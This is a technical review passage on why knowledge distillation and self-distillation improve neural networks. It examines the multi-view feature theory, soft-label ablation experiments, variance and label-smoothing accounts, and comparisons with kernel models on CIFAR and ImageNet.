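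Which feature the network learns depends on its random start, with a 50% chance for each. The chance that ten networks all miss a given feature is 1 in 1,024, so an ensemble of ten nearly always has all four features.

### What the soft label adds

About half the members of the ensemble have learned any given feature. For a multi-view image of class 1 with a faint $v_3$, class 1 therefore gets an average score of 0.5 from each of its two features, and class 2 gets 0.05. After rescaling, the scores are (2, 0.1).

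Now suppose a student has learned $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_4$. Its scores for this image are (2, 0). That answer is right, so the hard label provides no training signal to change it, but the student has to learn $v_3$ to match the 0.1. On this account, dark knowledge is information about the faint features in an image.

The student thus learns a missing feature of class 2 from images of class 1. For example, it can learn a feature of cats from photos of cars. Hard labels have the opposite effect on such images, because they set the target for "cat" to zero even when the car's headlights look catlike. Images of cats don't help much either once the student knows one cat feature, since most of them show both features and the student can already classify them by the one it knows.

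### The formal model

The theorems cover $k$ classes, where $k$ is sufficiently large. An input consists of $k^2$ patches, each a list of numbers, like the small squares that make up a photo. Every class has two features, and all $2k$ features are perpendicular to each other. Besides the features of its own class, an image contains each feature of the other classes with probability $s/k$, where $s$ is at most $k^{0.2}$. A feature occupies a fixed number of patches, and each of those patches has the form

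$$x_p = z_p\,v + (\text{traces of other features}) + (\text{Gaussian noise})$$

where $v$ is the feature and $z_p$ its strength there. The strengths, added up over a feature's patches, differ between the two kinds of image.

| | Multi-view image | Single-view image |
|---|---|---|
| Features of its own class | both at least 1 | one at least 1, the other about ρ |
| Features of other classes, if present | up to 0.4 | close to 0 |

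A share $\mu$ of the images is single-view, $\rho$ is a small number, and every label is correct.

The network has $m$ filters for each class. A filter $w_{i,r}$ is a weight vector that the network compares with every patch, and the score for class $i$ is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p}\widetilde{\text{ReLU}}\big(\langle w_{i,r},\,x_p\rangle\big)$$

The ordinary ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The smoothed version used here suppresses weak signals because it grows like the fourth power of its input while the input is small, and linearly after that. A linear classifier would fail on these data because the traces of other features can reach $k^{-1.5}$ per patch, which adds up to $\sqrt{k}$ over all the patches, while the real signal is only about 1.

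Two filters per class, one for each feature, would be enough for a perfect classifier. The network has many more, but ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy still doesn't find a perfect solution.

The shape of the activation function explains why. Let $x$ be the best alignment between any of the class's filters and one of its features. Early in training, $x$ is tiny and grows roughly according to

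$$\frac{dx}{dt} = S\,x^3, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{1-2S\,x_0^2\,t}}$$

where $S$ measures how strong the feature is in the multi-view training images. This growth is very slow at first and then explosive. Suppose two features have the same $S$, and their alignments start at 1 and 0.9 in some tiny unit. When the first one takes off, the second has only reached about 2.1. The multi-view images are then soon classified correctly, their gradient fades, and the second feature remains close to its starting size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a lottery, because the starting weights largely decide the winner.

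Some single-view images contain only a faint trace of the winning feature, with strength $\rho$. The filters respond weakly to the patches with that trace, and the network memorizes these images by fitting the noise in those patches.

### The four theorems

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, each of the following models reaches 100% training accuracy and has the test error listed.

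| Model | Features learned, out of 2k | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on the labels | about k | 0.49μ to 0.51μ |
| Ensemble of such networks | all | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | all | at most 0.001μ |
| Self-distilled student | about 1.5k | at most 0.26μ |

With $\mu = 0.2$, as in the two-class example, the first row gives an error of 10%. In the theorems, $\mu$ shrinks towards zero as the number of classes grows, so they describe the ratios between the errors but not the size of the gain in percentage points. The narrow range in the first row is consistent with real networks, where runs from different random starts differ very little in accuracy even though averaging their outputs helps a lot.

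The student of the ensemble starts from new random weights and trains on the labels and the soft labels together. The soft labels have a far larger learning rate, which corresponds to a mixing weight $\xi$ close to 1. They are also quite unlike those that practitioners use. In place of the usual temperature, Allen-Zhu and Li cap the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(\min(\tau^2F_i,\,1)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\min(\tau^2F_j,\,1)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\log^2 k}$$

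They also scale up the ensemble's scores until every class with a feature in the image reaches the cap. If a multi-view image contains features of 20 classes, its soft label gives 5% to each, including the correct one. The soft label shows which classes have features in the image but not how strong those features are, and only the original label identifies the true class. The cap simplifies the analysis, but it also makes faint features as prominent as strong ones, so the theorem doesn't establish that the much weaker signal in an ordinary soft label would be enough.

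If every student distilled from an ensemble learns all the features, averaging several students should improve accuracy only a little. In the image experiments, averaging still added about 2 points for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, compared with 5 points for networks trained on the labels. This suggests that real students learn many of the ensemble's features but not all.

### Why the error halves

In self-distillation, the random starts of the teacher and the student each favor one feature per class, and they favor the same one half the time. Their combined set therefore contains one feature for a class with probability 1/2 and two otherwise, an average of 1.5. A single-view image is misclassified only if neither random start favored the feature it shows, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The error therefore falls from $0.5\mu$ to $0.25\mu$, and the bound of $0.26\mu$ allows for smaller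 terms.

In the two-class example, suppose the teacher has learned $v_1$ and $v_3$ and the student has learned $v_1$ and $v_4$. For a multi-view image of class 1 with a faint $v_3$, the teacher's scores are (1, 0.1) and the student's are (1, 0). By matching the teacher, the student learns $v_3$. It then has three of the four features and fails only on images that show $v_2$ alone, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two networks, distilled into one of them.

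Their theorem covers a single round, but the argument seems to apply to further rounds. Each new student would add the features favored by its own random start to those its teacher learned, and the error would halve each time, to $0.125\mu$ and then $0.0625\mu$. In real networks, though, repeating self-distillation brings only very small additional gains, as Allen-Zhu and Li mention.

Incomplete transfer could explain the difference. Suppose each student picks up only half of the features that its teacher knows and it lacks. The error on single-view images then falls from 50% for the first teacher to 37.5% after one round, 34.4% after two and 33.6% after three, and never drops below a third. Most of the gain comes in the first round. Because the error never rises, the multi-view account still can't explain why accuracy eventually fell in the long chains of Mobahi and colleagues.

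The predicted gain is also too large. In Allen-Zhu and Li's image experiments, self-distillation removed between 5% and 17% of the errors, rather than the predicted half. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the theorem assumes that every error comes from a missing view, and real networks make many errors for other reasons.

### The student in the theorem and the student in practice

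An ordinary self-distilled student learns from the teacher's predictions from the start, but the student in the theorem trains in two stages. It first trains on the original labels alone, as the teacher did, until it reaches perfect training accuracy, by which point it has learned a full set of its own features. It then trains only on the teacher's soft labels.

This matters because the proof must account for both halves of the combined set. Allen-Zhu and Li write that the student's own features come from the gradient of the original loss and the teacher's features from the gradient of the distillation loss. Pure distillation from scratch has no original loss. The student's starting weights still favor some features, but the soft labels favor the teacher's. If a feature appears faintly in an image of another class, the target for the feature's own class is positive when the teacher has learned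 that feature and about zero when it hasn't. It is plausible that such a student would learn mostly the teacher's features, and the theorem does not rule this out.

If the student's own features depend on the labels, keeping the labels in the loss should help. In Furlanello and colleagues' experiments, this helped language models but not DenseNets.

The second stage also uses an unusual update. Write $p_i(F)$ and $p_i(G)$ for the capped probabilities that the student and the teacher give to class $i$. Each filter of class $i$ then changes by

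$$-\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(0,\;p_i(F)-p_i(G)\big)\,\nabla F_i(X)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the average runs over the training set. The update raises the student's score for a class when the student's probability is below the teacher's. If it is above the teacher's, nothing happens. An ordinary distillation loss corrects the student in both directions.

In the two-class example, the student has learned $v_4$ and the teacher hasn't. For an image of class 1 with a faint $v_4$, the student's scores are (1, 0.1) and the teacher's are (1, 0). An ordinary loss would push the student's 0.1 down and so weaken $v_4$, which is useful on class 2. A student that minimized this loss completely would reproduce the teacher and lack the same features. The truncated, one-sided update lets the student add the teacher's features without losing its own. Allen-Zhu and Li adopted the truncation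 to simplify the proof for the ensemble's student, where it matters little because the ensemble has every feature. In self-distillation the proof relies on it much more, and the halving may not hold without it.

Their main defense is an experiment with a three-stage process on image networks, in which two networks train independently on the labels and one of them then continues training to match the other. They report that its test accuracy was extremely close to that of ordinary self-distillation, but they give no figures. The similarity is reassuring, but two procedures can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The ordinary procedure in their experiments also used Hinton and colleagues' loss, which can include the original labels, so the result is not clear evidence about pure distillation.

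The theory and the regularization account predict different results when a student starts from the same initial weights as its teacher. In the theorem, which features a network learns depends almost entirely on its starting weights, and if student and teacher are identical, the second stage changes nothing. Such a student should therefore gain little, whereas stronger regularization would help from any start. A clean test would also have to fix the order of the training examples, which is a second source of randomness in real networks.

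The theory also does not readily explain the gains that Mobahi and colleagues found when they trained students on the teacher's hard labels, which contain no information about faint features.

### Balanced views, many classes and structured data

The theorem on self-distillation makes one more assumption than the others: the two features of a class must be almost equally strong in the multi-view images. Otherwise one of them wins the lottery more often. Suppose it wins with probability $p$ in both networks, and single-view images show each feature equally often. A single network still fails on half of the single-view images, whatever $p$ is. Both networks miss the stronger feature with probability $(1-p)^2$ and the weaker one with probability $p^2$, so the error after self-distillation is

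$$\frac{(1-p)^2+p^2}{2}\,\mu$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is $0.25\mu$. With $p = 0.9$ it is $0.41\mu$, a reduction of 18%, which is much closer to what is observed in image networks. If every network learns the same feature, self-distillation brings no gain. Allen-Zhu and Li note that their result extends to unbalanced views, but with a smaller improvement. Ensembles are less sensitive to the imbalance. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that each network has a non-negligible chance of learning the weaker feature, so a large enough ensemble will contain some networks that learned it.

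The theorems require a "sufficiently large" number of classes $k$, but it is unclear how large. In the main text, the strength $\rho$ of the nearly missing feature is $k^{-0.01}$, which only falls to 0.1 at $10^{100}$ classes. The appendix allows other choices, such as $k^{-0.2}$, which reaches 0.1 at 100,000 classes but is still about 0.4 at 100. The theorems don't apply directly to two classes, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that a version for a small fixed $k$ would need more features per class. The theorems are best read as a demonstration that the mechanism can work, not as a calculation for CIFAR-100. The proof for self-distillation is also much shorter than the others and leaves the reader to adapt their arguments.

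Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the benefit of an ensemble depends on the structure of the data by training on synthetic data without that structure. They drew inputs from Gaussian distributions or mixtures of them, assigned them to ten classes with a linear function or a small network, and trained several kinds of network on them. With or without label noise, an ensemble of ten was rarely more than a percentage point more accurate than the best single network. They conclude that different random starts are not enough for an ensemble to help and that the data must offer several ways to recognize a class. The comparison somewhat understates the ensemble's gain, because it uses the best of the ten networks instead of their average. Accuracies typically varied by 0.2 to 1 points between runs, so this choice could hide a gain of about 1 point, but not 5.

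The theory also assumes clean labels, which limits what it can explain. It can't account for the gains that linear probes make on corrupted labels, since a linear probe with a penalty has a single best solution whatever its starting weights. Denoising and the multi-view mechanism could both operate in the same deep network, in which case it would be hard to tell from a gain on noisy data how much each contributes.

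### Later work on the multi-view theory

Several later papers apply the data model to other training methods. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) uses it to analyze FixMatch, which trains a network on both labeled and unlabeled images, using the network's own confident predictions as labels for the unlabeled ones. FixMatch is related to self-distillation but has no separate teacher. The paper keeps the two features per class and the small share of single-view images, and its experiments support the existence of several independent features within a class.

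*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the two-class example to adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. In its version, 60% of the images are multi-view and each kind of single-view image makes up 20%. It treats the single-view images as hard to learn. By the original argument, a network trained on hard labels would classify 80% of new images correctly, and a self-distilled student about 90%. Neither paper discusses the theorem on self-distillation or its two-stage student.

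Pham and colleagues tested the account on image networks, but a direct test would require a way to tell which features a network has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li support their hypothesis with synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons, but *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) points out that they don't explain how to estimate which views a given model uses for a given input. *Minimal Sufficient Views* proposes its own measure and finds that models whose predictions rest on more of these views are more accurate. However, each view it identifies is specific to one image and one model, whereas the theory requires features that recur across all the images of a class, so the measure can't show whether a student has combined its teacher's features with its own.

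## Experiments that alter the soft labels

In the multi-view theory, soft labels help because they reveal features that the student lacks. Hinton and colleagues had a more general idea of dark knowledge, which is that the ratios between the probabilities of wrong classes show how a network generalizes. For example, a network that recognizes a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". Researchers can test whether this information matters by altering part of the soft label and retraining the student.

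### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from their MNIST student's training set. The student could learn about threes only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. It still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, or 87%. It missed most of the others because it had learned too low a bias (offset) for the class. Raising this bias by 3.5 left only 14 errors on threes, an accuracy of 98.6%. That figure is a little optimistic because Hinton and colleagues picked the value that worked best on the test set.

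In a harder version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test images, or 13.2% after a similar correction. A model that could recognize only those two digits would misclassify about 80%.

Soft labels can therefore carry a lot of information about classes. But this teacher was larger than the student and had trained on thousands of 3s. A self-distilled student is the same size as its teacher and trains on the same images, so the experiment doesn't explain how it could be more accurate than its teacher.

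### Shuffled probabilities and confidence weights

Furlanello and colleagues tested teachers and students of equal size. For each class, the gradient of the distillation loss is the student's probability minus the teacher's. They split it into a part for the teacher's top class and a part for all the others. The first part looks much like ordinary training in which uncertain examples count for less, so they asked whether distillation was only a way of weighting examples. They ran two controls:

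- **Shuffled probabilities.** The teacher's top probability stays in place, and the rest are randomly reassigned among the other classes. A label of 94.7% dog, 4.7% wolf and 0.6% car might become 94.7% dog, 0.6% wolf and 4.7% car. This removes the information about which classes are similar but keeps the label equally soft.
- **Confidence weights.** The student trains on hard labels, and each image counts in proportion to the teacher's top probability for it. This removes the soft label altogether and keeps only the teacher's confidence in each image.

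The table shows the test error on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of DenseNet.

| Network | Teacher | Normal student | Shuffled probabilities | Confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

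On average, normal distillation lowered the error by 0.99 points, shuffled probabilities by 0.38 and confidence weights by 0.11. Furlanello and colleagues write that the weights helped three of the four networks, but their table shows two gains, a tie and a loss. Shuffling helped all four, so some of the benefit of distillation doesn't depend on knowing which classes are similar.

The exact shares are uncertain. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second normal student from each teacher with a different random seed. For the smallest network, the two students had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%, a difference larger than any of the gains from shuffling. For the other three networks, the two students' errors differed by at most 0.13 points. Shuffling also adds false information as well as removing real information, since the shuffled labels imply that some dogs look like cars. A control without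 this false information might have kept more of the gain.

The confidence weights may have varied too little to have much effect. *Knowledge Distillation in Generations* (2018) measured the predictions of a 110-layer ResNet on its CIFAR-100 training images. On average, the network assigned 99.28% of the probability to its top class, 0.57% to the second and 0.09% to the third. If the DenseNets were similarly confident, nearly all the weights were almost equal. Furlanello and colleagues also didn't raise the temperature, so any dark knowledge in their soft labels would then have been confined to a very small share of the probability.

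### Sampled labels and true probabilities

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason why soft labels could help. Some images are ambiguous. Suppose that, given everything visible in a blurry photo, it shows a dog with probability 0.8 and a cat with probability 0.2. These are its true class probabilities, but the dataset contains only one label, which is in effect a random draw from them.

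Now suppose the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. Its cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ if the label is "dog" and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ if it is "cat". The expected loss is

$$0.8 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.204 = 0.526$$

With the true probabilities as a soft label, the loss is exactly 0.526 every time. With hard labels it is 0.526 only on average, and its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1.204-0.357)^2 = 0.115$. Over a whole dataset, the variance of the loss on a random example has two parts:

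$$\text{Var}(\text{loss}) = \text{Var}_x\big(\text{expected loss on } x\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{variance due to the label of } x\big]$$

True class probabilities remove the second part of the variance and leave the first, which comes from differences between images. Menon and colleagues prove that the variance with true probabilities is never higher than with hard labels. The two variances are equal only if every label is certain or the student's loss is the same for every class an image could belong to.

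A student with a less variable loss is less likely to learn from chance errors in the labels. Take ten near-identical photos, each with an 80% chance of the label "dog". In about 3% of such groups, "dog" fails to get a majority, and a student that follows the group average can't reliably choose it. Training on the true probabilities avoids this problem. Menon and colleagues support the general case with a bound on the student's expected loss on new data, which gets tighter as the variance falls. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that they don't explain why minimizing the less variable loss should raise accuracy. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, since a bound on the loss doesn't determine accuracy. But Menon and colleagues also ran a simulation with two overlapping Gaussian classes, in which logistic regressions trained on true probabilities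 were clearly more accurate than those trained on hard labels when there were few training examples.

### Why an equal teacher may give poor probabilities

No real teacher knows the true probabilities. If $p^t$ are the teacher's probabilities and $p^*$ the true ones, Menon and colleagues show that the mean squared gap between the student's training loss and its expected loss on new data is at most

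$$\frac{1}{N}\,\text{Var}\big(\text{distillation loss on one example}\big) + C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t-p^*\|\big)^2$$

for a fixed student, where $N$ is the number of examples and $C$ a constant. More data shrink the first term but not the second. A good teacher is therefore one with good probabilities, which need not be the most accurate one.

One experiment used artificial teachers with equal accuracy to test whether students learn better when the teacher's probabilities are closer to the true ones. Some teachers distorted the true probabilities, for example by changing 0.8 to 0.97 or 0.51. Neither distortion changed the top class, but students learned best from the undistorted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, ResNet teachers became more accurate as their depth increased from 8 to 56 layers, yet the 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities on test images and produced the best 8-layer student.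 *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) also finds that students are more accurate when the teacher's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

A self-distillation teacher is trained on the same single label per image that the student would have been, so it has no special access to these probabilities. If it fits those labels perfectly, its outputs are almost identical to them. The 110-layer ResNet that was 99.28% confident on its training images classified only 71.55% of test images correctly. Raising the temperature can make such a teacher less overconfident. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer ResNet into a 14-layer one, a temperature of 2 gave the best probabilities, but a temperature of 3 gave the best student.

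Their bound also assumes that teacher and student train on separate examples, but in self-distillation they train on the same ones. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound for this case, which also depends on how far the teacher is from the true probabilities. The paper also proposes cross-fitting, in which each example gets its soft label from a teacher that did not train on it. If the teacher did train on the examples it labels, it can reduce the variance only by averaging over similar images instead of memorizing each label. The dog-photo example in the proofs about wrong labels relies on the same averaging, but with labeling errors instead of ambiguity.

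A teacher with the same capacity as its student may rank the wrong classes better than it estimates their exact probabilities. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) plots examples in which larger teachers gave more uniform probabilities to the wrong classes, but teachers of different sizes largely agreed on which classes resembled each other.

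### Label smoothing

Soft labels don't require a teacher at all. Label smoothing, a common regularization method, takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the labeled class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,(\text{hard label}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Label smoothing with parameter $\varepsilon$ is the same as distillation with a mixing weight of $\xi = \varepsilon$ from a teacher that gives every class equal probability. Yuan and colleagues (2020) pointed this out and argued that the regularizing effect of soft labels matters at least as much as the knowledge they transfer. The earlier SVHN result, in which uniform targets did slightly better than a real teacher, fits this view.

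*Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) also describes distillation as a form of regularization. In its experiments, the student's advantage shrank with more training data or stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But label smoothing makes every label equally soft, whereas a teacher gives softer labels to some images than to others. Zhang and Sabuncu call this spread confidence diversity and measure it by how much the probability of the true class varies over the training set.

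One experiment ran ten rounds of pure distillation with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy generally rose, as did the average softness of the labels and their diversity. To separate the effects of softness and diversity, a second experiment varied the temperature of a single teacher. Softness kept rising with the temperature, but diversity leveled off at a temperature of about 2.5, and the student's accuracy stopped improving at about the same point. One round at a well-chosen temperature was much better than ten rounds at a temperature of 1.

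This is only a correlation, so they also compared self-distillation with label smoothing at equal average softness. Label smoothing used $\varepsilon = 0.15$. For self-distillation, they set $\xi = 0.4$ and adjusted the temperature until the true class had an average target of about 0.85, which requires the teacher to give it an average probability of about 62.5%. Self-distillation was more accurate in all the tests, which used a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CUB-200 (bird photos). They didn't tune the settings of either method, so the size of the advantage may not be representative.

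The comparison still doesn't separate diversity from class similarity, because the teacher's labels contain both. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore designed Beta smoothing, which gives softer labels to images on which the network is currently less confident, but spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. It beat ordinary label smoothing in every test except the ResNet on CIFAR-100, and on CUB-200 it came close to self-distillation. When they assigned the same range of softness to images at random, most of the advantage disappeared, so diversity is useful only when the more difficult images get the softer labels.

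These results seem to conflict with the weak effect of Furlanello and colleagues' confidence weights, which also depend on how difficult each image is for the teacher. However, a low weight reduces a difficult image's influence on training while still training the student towards full confidence in the label, whereas a softer label lowers the target confidence itself.

### Soft labels made from noise

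In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, using soft labels made without a teacher. They added random noise to each hard label and applied a softmax, so the probabilities of the wrong classes had no meaning.

| Training targets | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 70.04% |
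| Hard labels and soft labels made from noise | 70.49% |
| Hard labels and soft labels from a ResNet-50 | 71.10% |

The artificial labels produced a gain of 0.45 points, about 42% of the 1.06-point gain from the real teacher. Shuffling preserved a similar share in the DenseNet experiment (38%), though the match may be a coincidence. The real teacher here was larger than the student. The distilled students also trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 90, and the extra training may account for part of both gains.

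Ojha and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 teacher on images with altered colors, so its predictions rarely changed with color. Its student became less sensitive to color too, although the student never trained on such images. Artificial labels can raise a student's accuracy, but they reduced its sensitivity to color only slightly, so most of this effect depended on the teacher's own predictions.

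### Swapping one probability at a time

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, tested how far down the teacher's ranking of classes the soft labels carry useful information. They study dataset distillation, the attempt to replace a large training set with a very small one. The teacher trains on all the images, and the student trains on only a few images per class, with the teacher's soft labels. On TinyImageNet with ten images per class, soft labels raised the student's accuracy from 7.3% to 27.2%.

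For the label-swapping test, Qin and colleagues ranked the classes in each soft label by probability and swapped the value at one rank with the value at the last. Swapping values near the top made the student clearly worse, while swapping those further down made little difference. They conclude that the top of the label contains structured information and the rest is mostly noise.

The lower-ranked probabilities may still matter together. In another experiment, the teacher had trained for only seven passes over the data and reached 11% accuracy. A student needed about 10 images per class to match it when given all 200 probabilities, and about 40 when given only the top 32. By contrast, when Zhang and Sabuncu removed the lower half of the classes from a fully trained teacher's soft labels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet stayed about the same. An undertrained teacher spreads its probability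 over many classes, so dropping the lower ranks removes much more of the label.

Qin and colleagues also ran a new version of the missing-digit experiment. When they removed all the images of one class, the student still recognized it nearly as well as before. When they kept those images but set the class's probability to zero in the labels of all other images, accuracy on that class dropped sharply, to 0% with one image per class, and began to catch up only at 50 images per class. Dark knowledge helps most when the student has little data, so it may matter less in self-distillation, where the student has the full training set.

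### Information unrelated to class similarity

Soft labels can carry information other than which classes are similar. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) trained a small teacher network on random points in a plane, each randomly assigned to one of three classes. There was no pattern to learn, so the teacher could only memorize the labels. The paper then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. A student trained on hard labels got about 30% right, roughly chance level, while one trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50% right.

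A linear teacher shows how this is possible. With two classes, a soft label $p$ reveals the teacher's logit for that input, since

$$w \cdot x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each soft label gives one linear equation for the teacher's weights $w$. Suppose there are 1,600 weights and the teacher has memorized 2,400 random labels. A student trained on soft labels for 80% of the examples has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it can recover the weights exactly and use them to compute the 480 labels it never saw. Hard labels would give only the sign of each logit, which is not enough to do this. Behrens and Zdeborová found a sudden change to perfect recovery in logistic regression. They also found some leakage of unseen labels in larger networks, including a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on random associations.

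Cloud and colleagues (2025) found another kind of hidden transfer, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers, and the copy acquired the trait too. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. In an MNIST experiment, the student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match extra teacher outputs that did not correspond to any digit. It still classified more than half of the real digits correctly if it had started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

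The role of the shared start follows from a short calculation. Suppose training has moved the teacher from the common starting weights by a small step $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

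$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the inputs are. If the two start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to $\Delta$, and the argument fails. Self-distilled students normally start from new random weights, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain their gains. A student can recover a linear teacher without sharing its starting weights, because the equations have only one solution.

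### Copying a teacher and improving on it

A student that fully recovers its teacher can only match its accuracy. Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment with modular addition shows that transfer can even prevent improvement. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Small transformers first memorize the training examples and learn the general rule only much later. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training two teachers before either had learned the rule and trained a third until it had.

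At a temperature of 10, students of the first two teachers could learn to answer held-out examples that the teacher had memorized, in some cases perfectly. On sums that neither model had seen, they did no better than the teacher, even after training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost hard and carried little information about the teacher. With enough examples, students trained on these labels learned the rule and far surpassed the teachers that had only memorized. The third teacher had learned the same rule from hard labels by training for longer, so the students did not need a teacher's knowledge to learn it.

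## Experiments that set the explanations against each other

Many of the results from altered soft labels fit several explanations. Telling two explanations apart requires an experiment for which they predict different outcomes. Allen-Zhu and Li ran several such experiments to support their multi-view theory, and Pham and colleagues later ran others to challenge it.

### Models that cannot learn features

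Near its random starting weights $W_0$, a network $f$ is almost linear in its weights:

$$f(W,x) \approx f(W_0,x) + \langle W-W_0,\ \nabla f(W_0,x)\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla f(W_0,x)$ is a long list of numbers computed from the image $x$. A neural-kernel model uses these numbers as fixed features and learns only how to weight them. Allen-Zhu and Li built such models from image networks, built others by training only the last layer of a random network, and compared both kinds with ordinary ResNets.

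The multi-view theory predicts that self-distillation will fail in kernel models, because they can't learn the teacher's features. The regularization theorems are about kernel models, and predict a gain if the teacher has too little regularization and a loss if it has too much. The dark-knowledge account predicts that both kernel models and neural networks should gain, since a kernel model's soft labels also rank the wrong classes. The denoising account predicts little gain for either, because most CIFAR labels are correct.

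| Model | Benchmark | Single model | Self-distilled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, ResNet10-2 | CIFAR-10 | 69.15% | 66.09% | −3.06 |
| Kernel, ResNet16-2 | CIFAR-10 | 68.32% | 70.61% | +2.29 |
| Kernel, ResNet16-5 | CIFAR-10 | 74.21% | 75.66% | +1.45 |
| Kernel, ResNet10-4 | CIFAR-100 | 31.90% | 27.64% | −4.26 |
| Network, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 71.66% | 73.14% | +1.48 |
| Network, ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.51% | 83.56% | +2.05 |

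Overall, self-distillation improved three of nine kernel models on CIFAR-10 and none of four on CIFAR-100. It improved all six networks on both benchmarks.

The comparison is unfair to the kernel models because their baseline is the best of ten runs, while the networks' baseline is the mean of ten. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The networks' standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.43 points, so all 12 gains would probably remain with a best-of-ten baseline. Allen-Zhu and Li give no standard deviation for the kernel models, whose 13 results changed by an average of −1.2 points. If each student comes from a single run, a standard deviation of 0.8 points would produce that average even if self-distillation had no effect, and a larger one would mean that self-distillation had helped.

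Comparing self-distilled students with students of an ensemble avoids this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained students on the averaged predictions of ten models. For the kernel models, this ensemble was 2 to 8 points more accurate than the best single model, but its student beat the self-distilled student in only 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. For the networks, the ensemble's student was more accurate in all 12 cases. Ordinary networks can evidently learn something from a better teacher that kernel models mostly can't, as the multi-view theory predicts.

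### What the kernel results mean for regularization

The regularization account allows for losses in accuracy, so the mixed results don't refute it. Dang and colleagues proved that in ridge regression, putting positive weight on the predictions of a teacher with too much regularization makes the student worse. Perhaps most of the kernel models had too much regularization and all of the networks too little. Too little is at least plausible for the networks, since they fitted their training sets almost perfectly. If the kernel models did have too much, repeating the experiment with weaker and weaker penalties should at some point turn their losses into gains. Allen-Zhu and Li used one training recipe for all their kernel models, so their results can't settle this.

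The theorems also assume that teacher and student have the same kernel. Here the features depend on the random initialization, so a student with a new initialization has a different kernel from its teacher. It has to fit the teacher's predictions using features that only partly match the teacher's, and may lose some of the signal even if neither model has a penalty. A fairer test would give both models the same features.

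The kernel results weaken the case for applying the regularization theorems to ordinary networks, because the two kinds of model responded quite differently to distillation.

### One teacher or ten

The same data allow another test, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't discuss. In their theory, when the student lacks a feature, a single teacher has it at most half the time, while a large ensemble nearly always has it. Self-distillation should therefore gain at most half as much as distillation from an ensemble. If soft labels instead help mainly as a regularizer, almost any reasonable teacher should work, and the two gains should be similar.

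Across the 12 network results, self-distillation achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from distilling from a ten-network ensemble, with an average of 77%. For example, the wider ResNet-34-2 rose from 77.01% to 79.07% on CIFAR-100 with one teacher and to 79.23% with ten. The individual percentages are rough, especially on CIFAR-10, where the gains are below one percentage point. But all 12 are above half, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't depend on what a second network has learned.

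The theory could still explain this if real students learn a smaller share of an ensemble's features than of a single teacher's. In an average of ten networks, a feature that only half of them learned appears at half strength, which might make it harder for the student to learn.

### Data without multiple views

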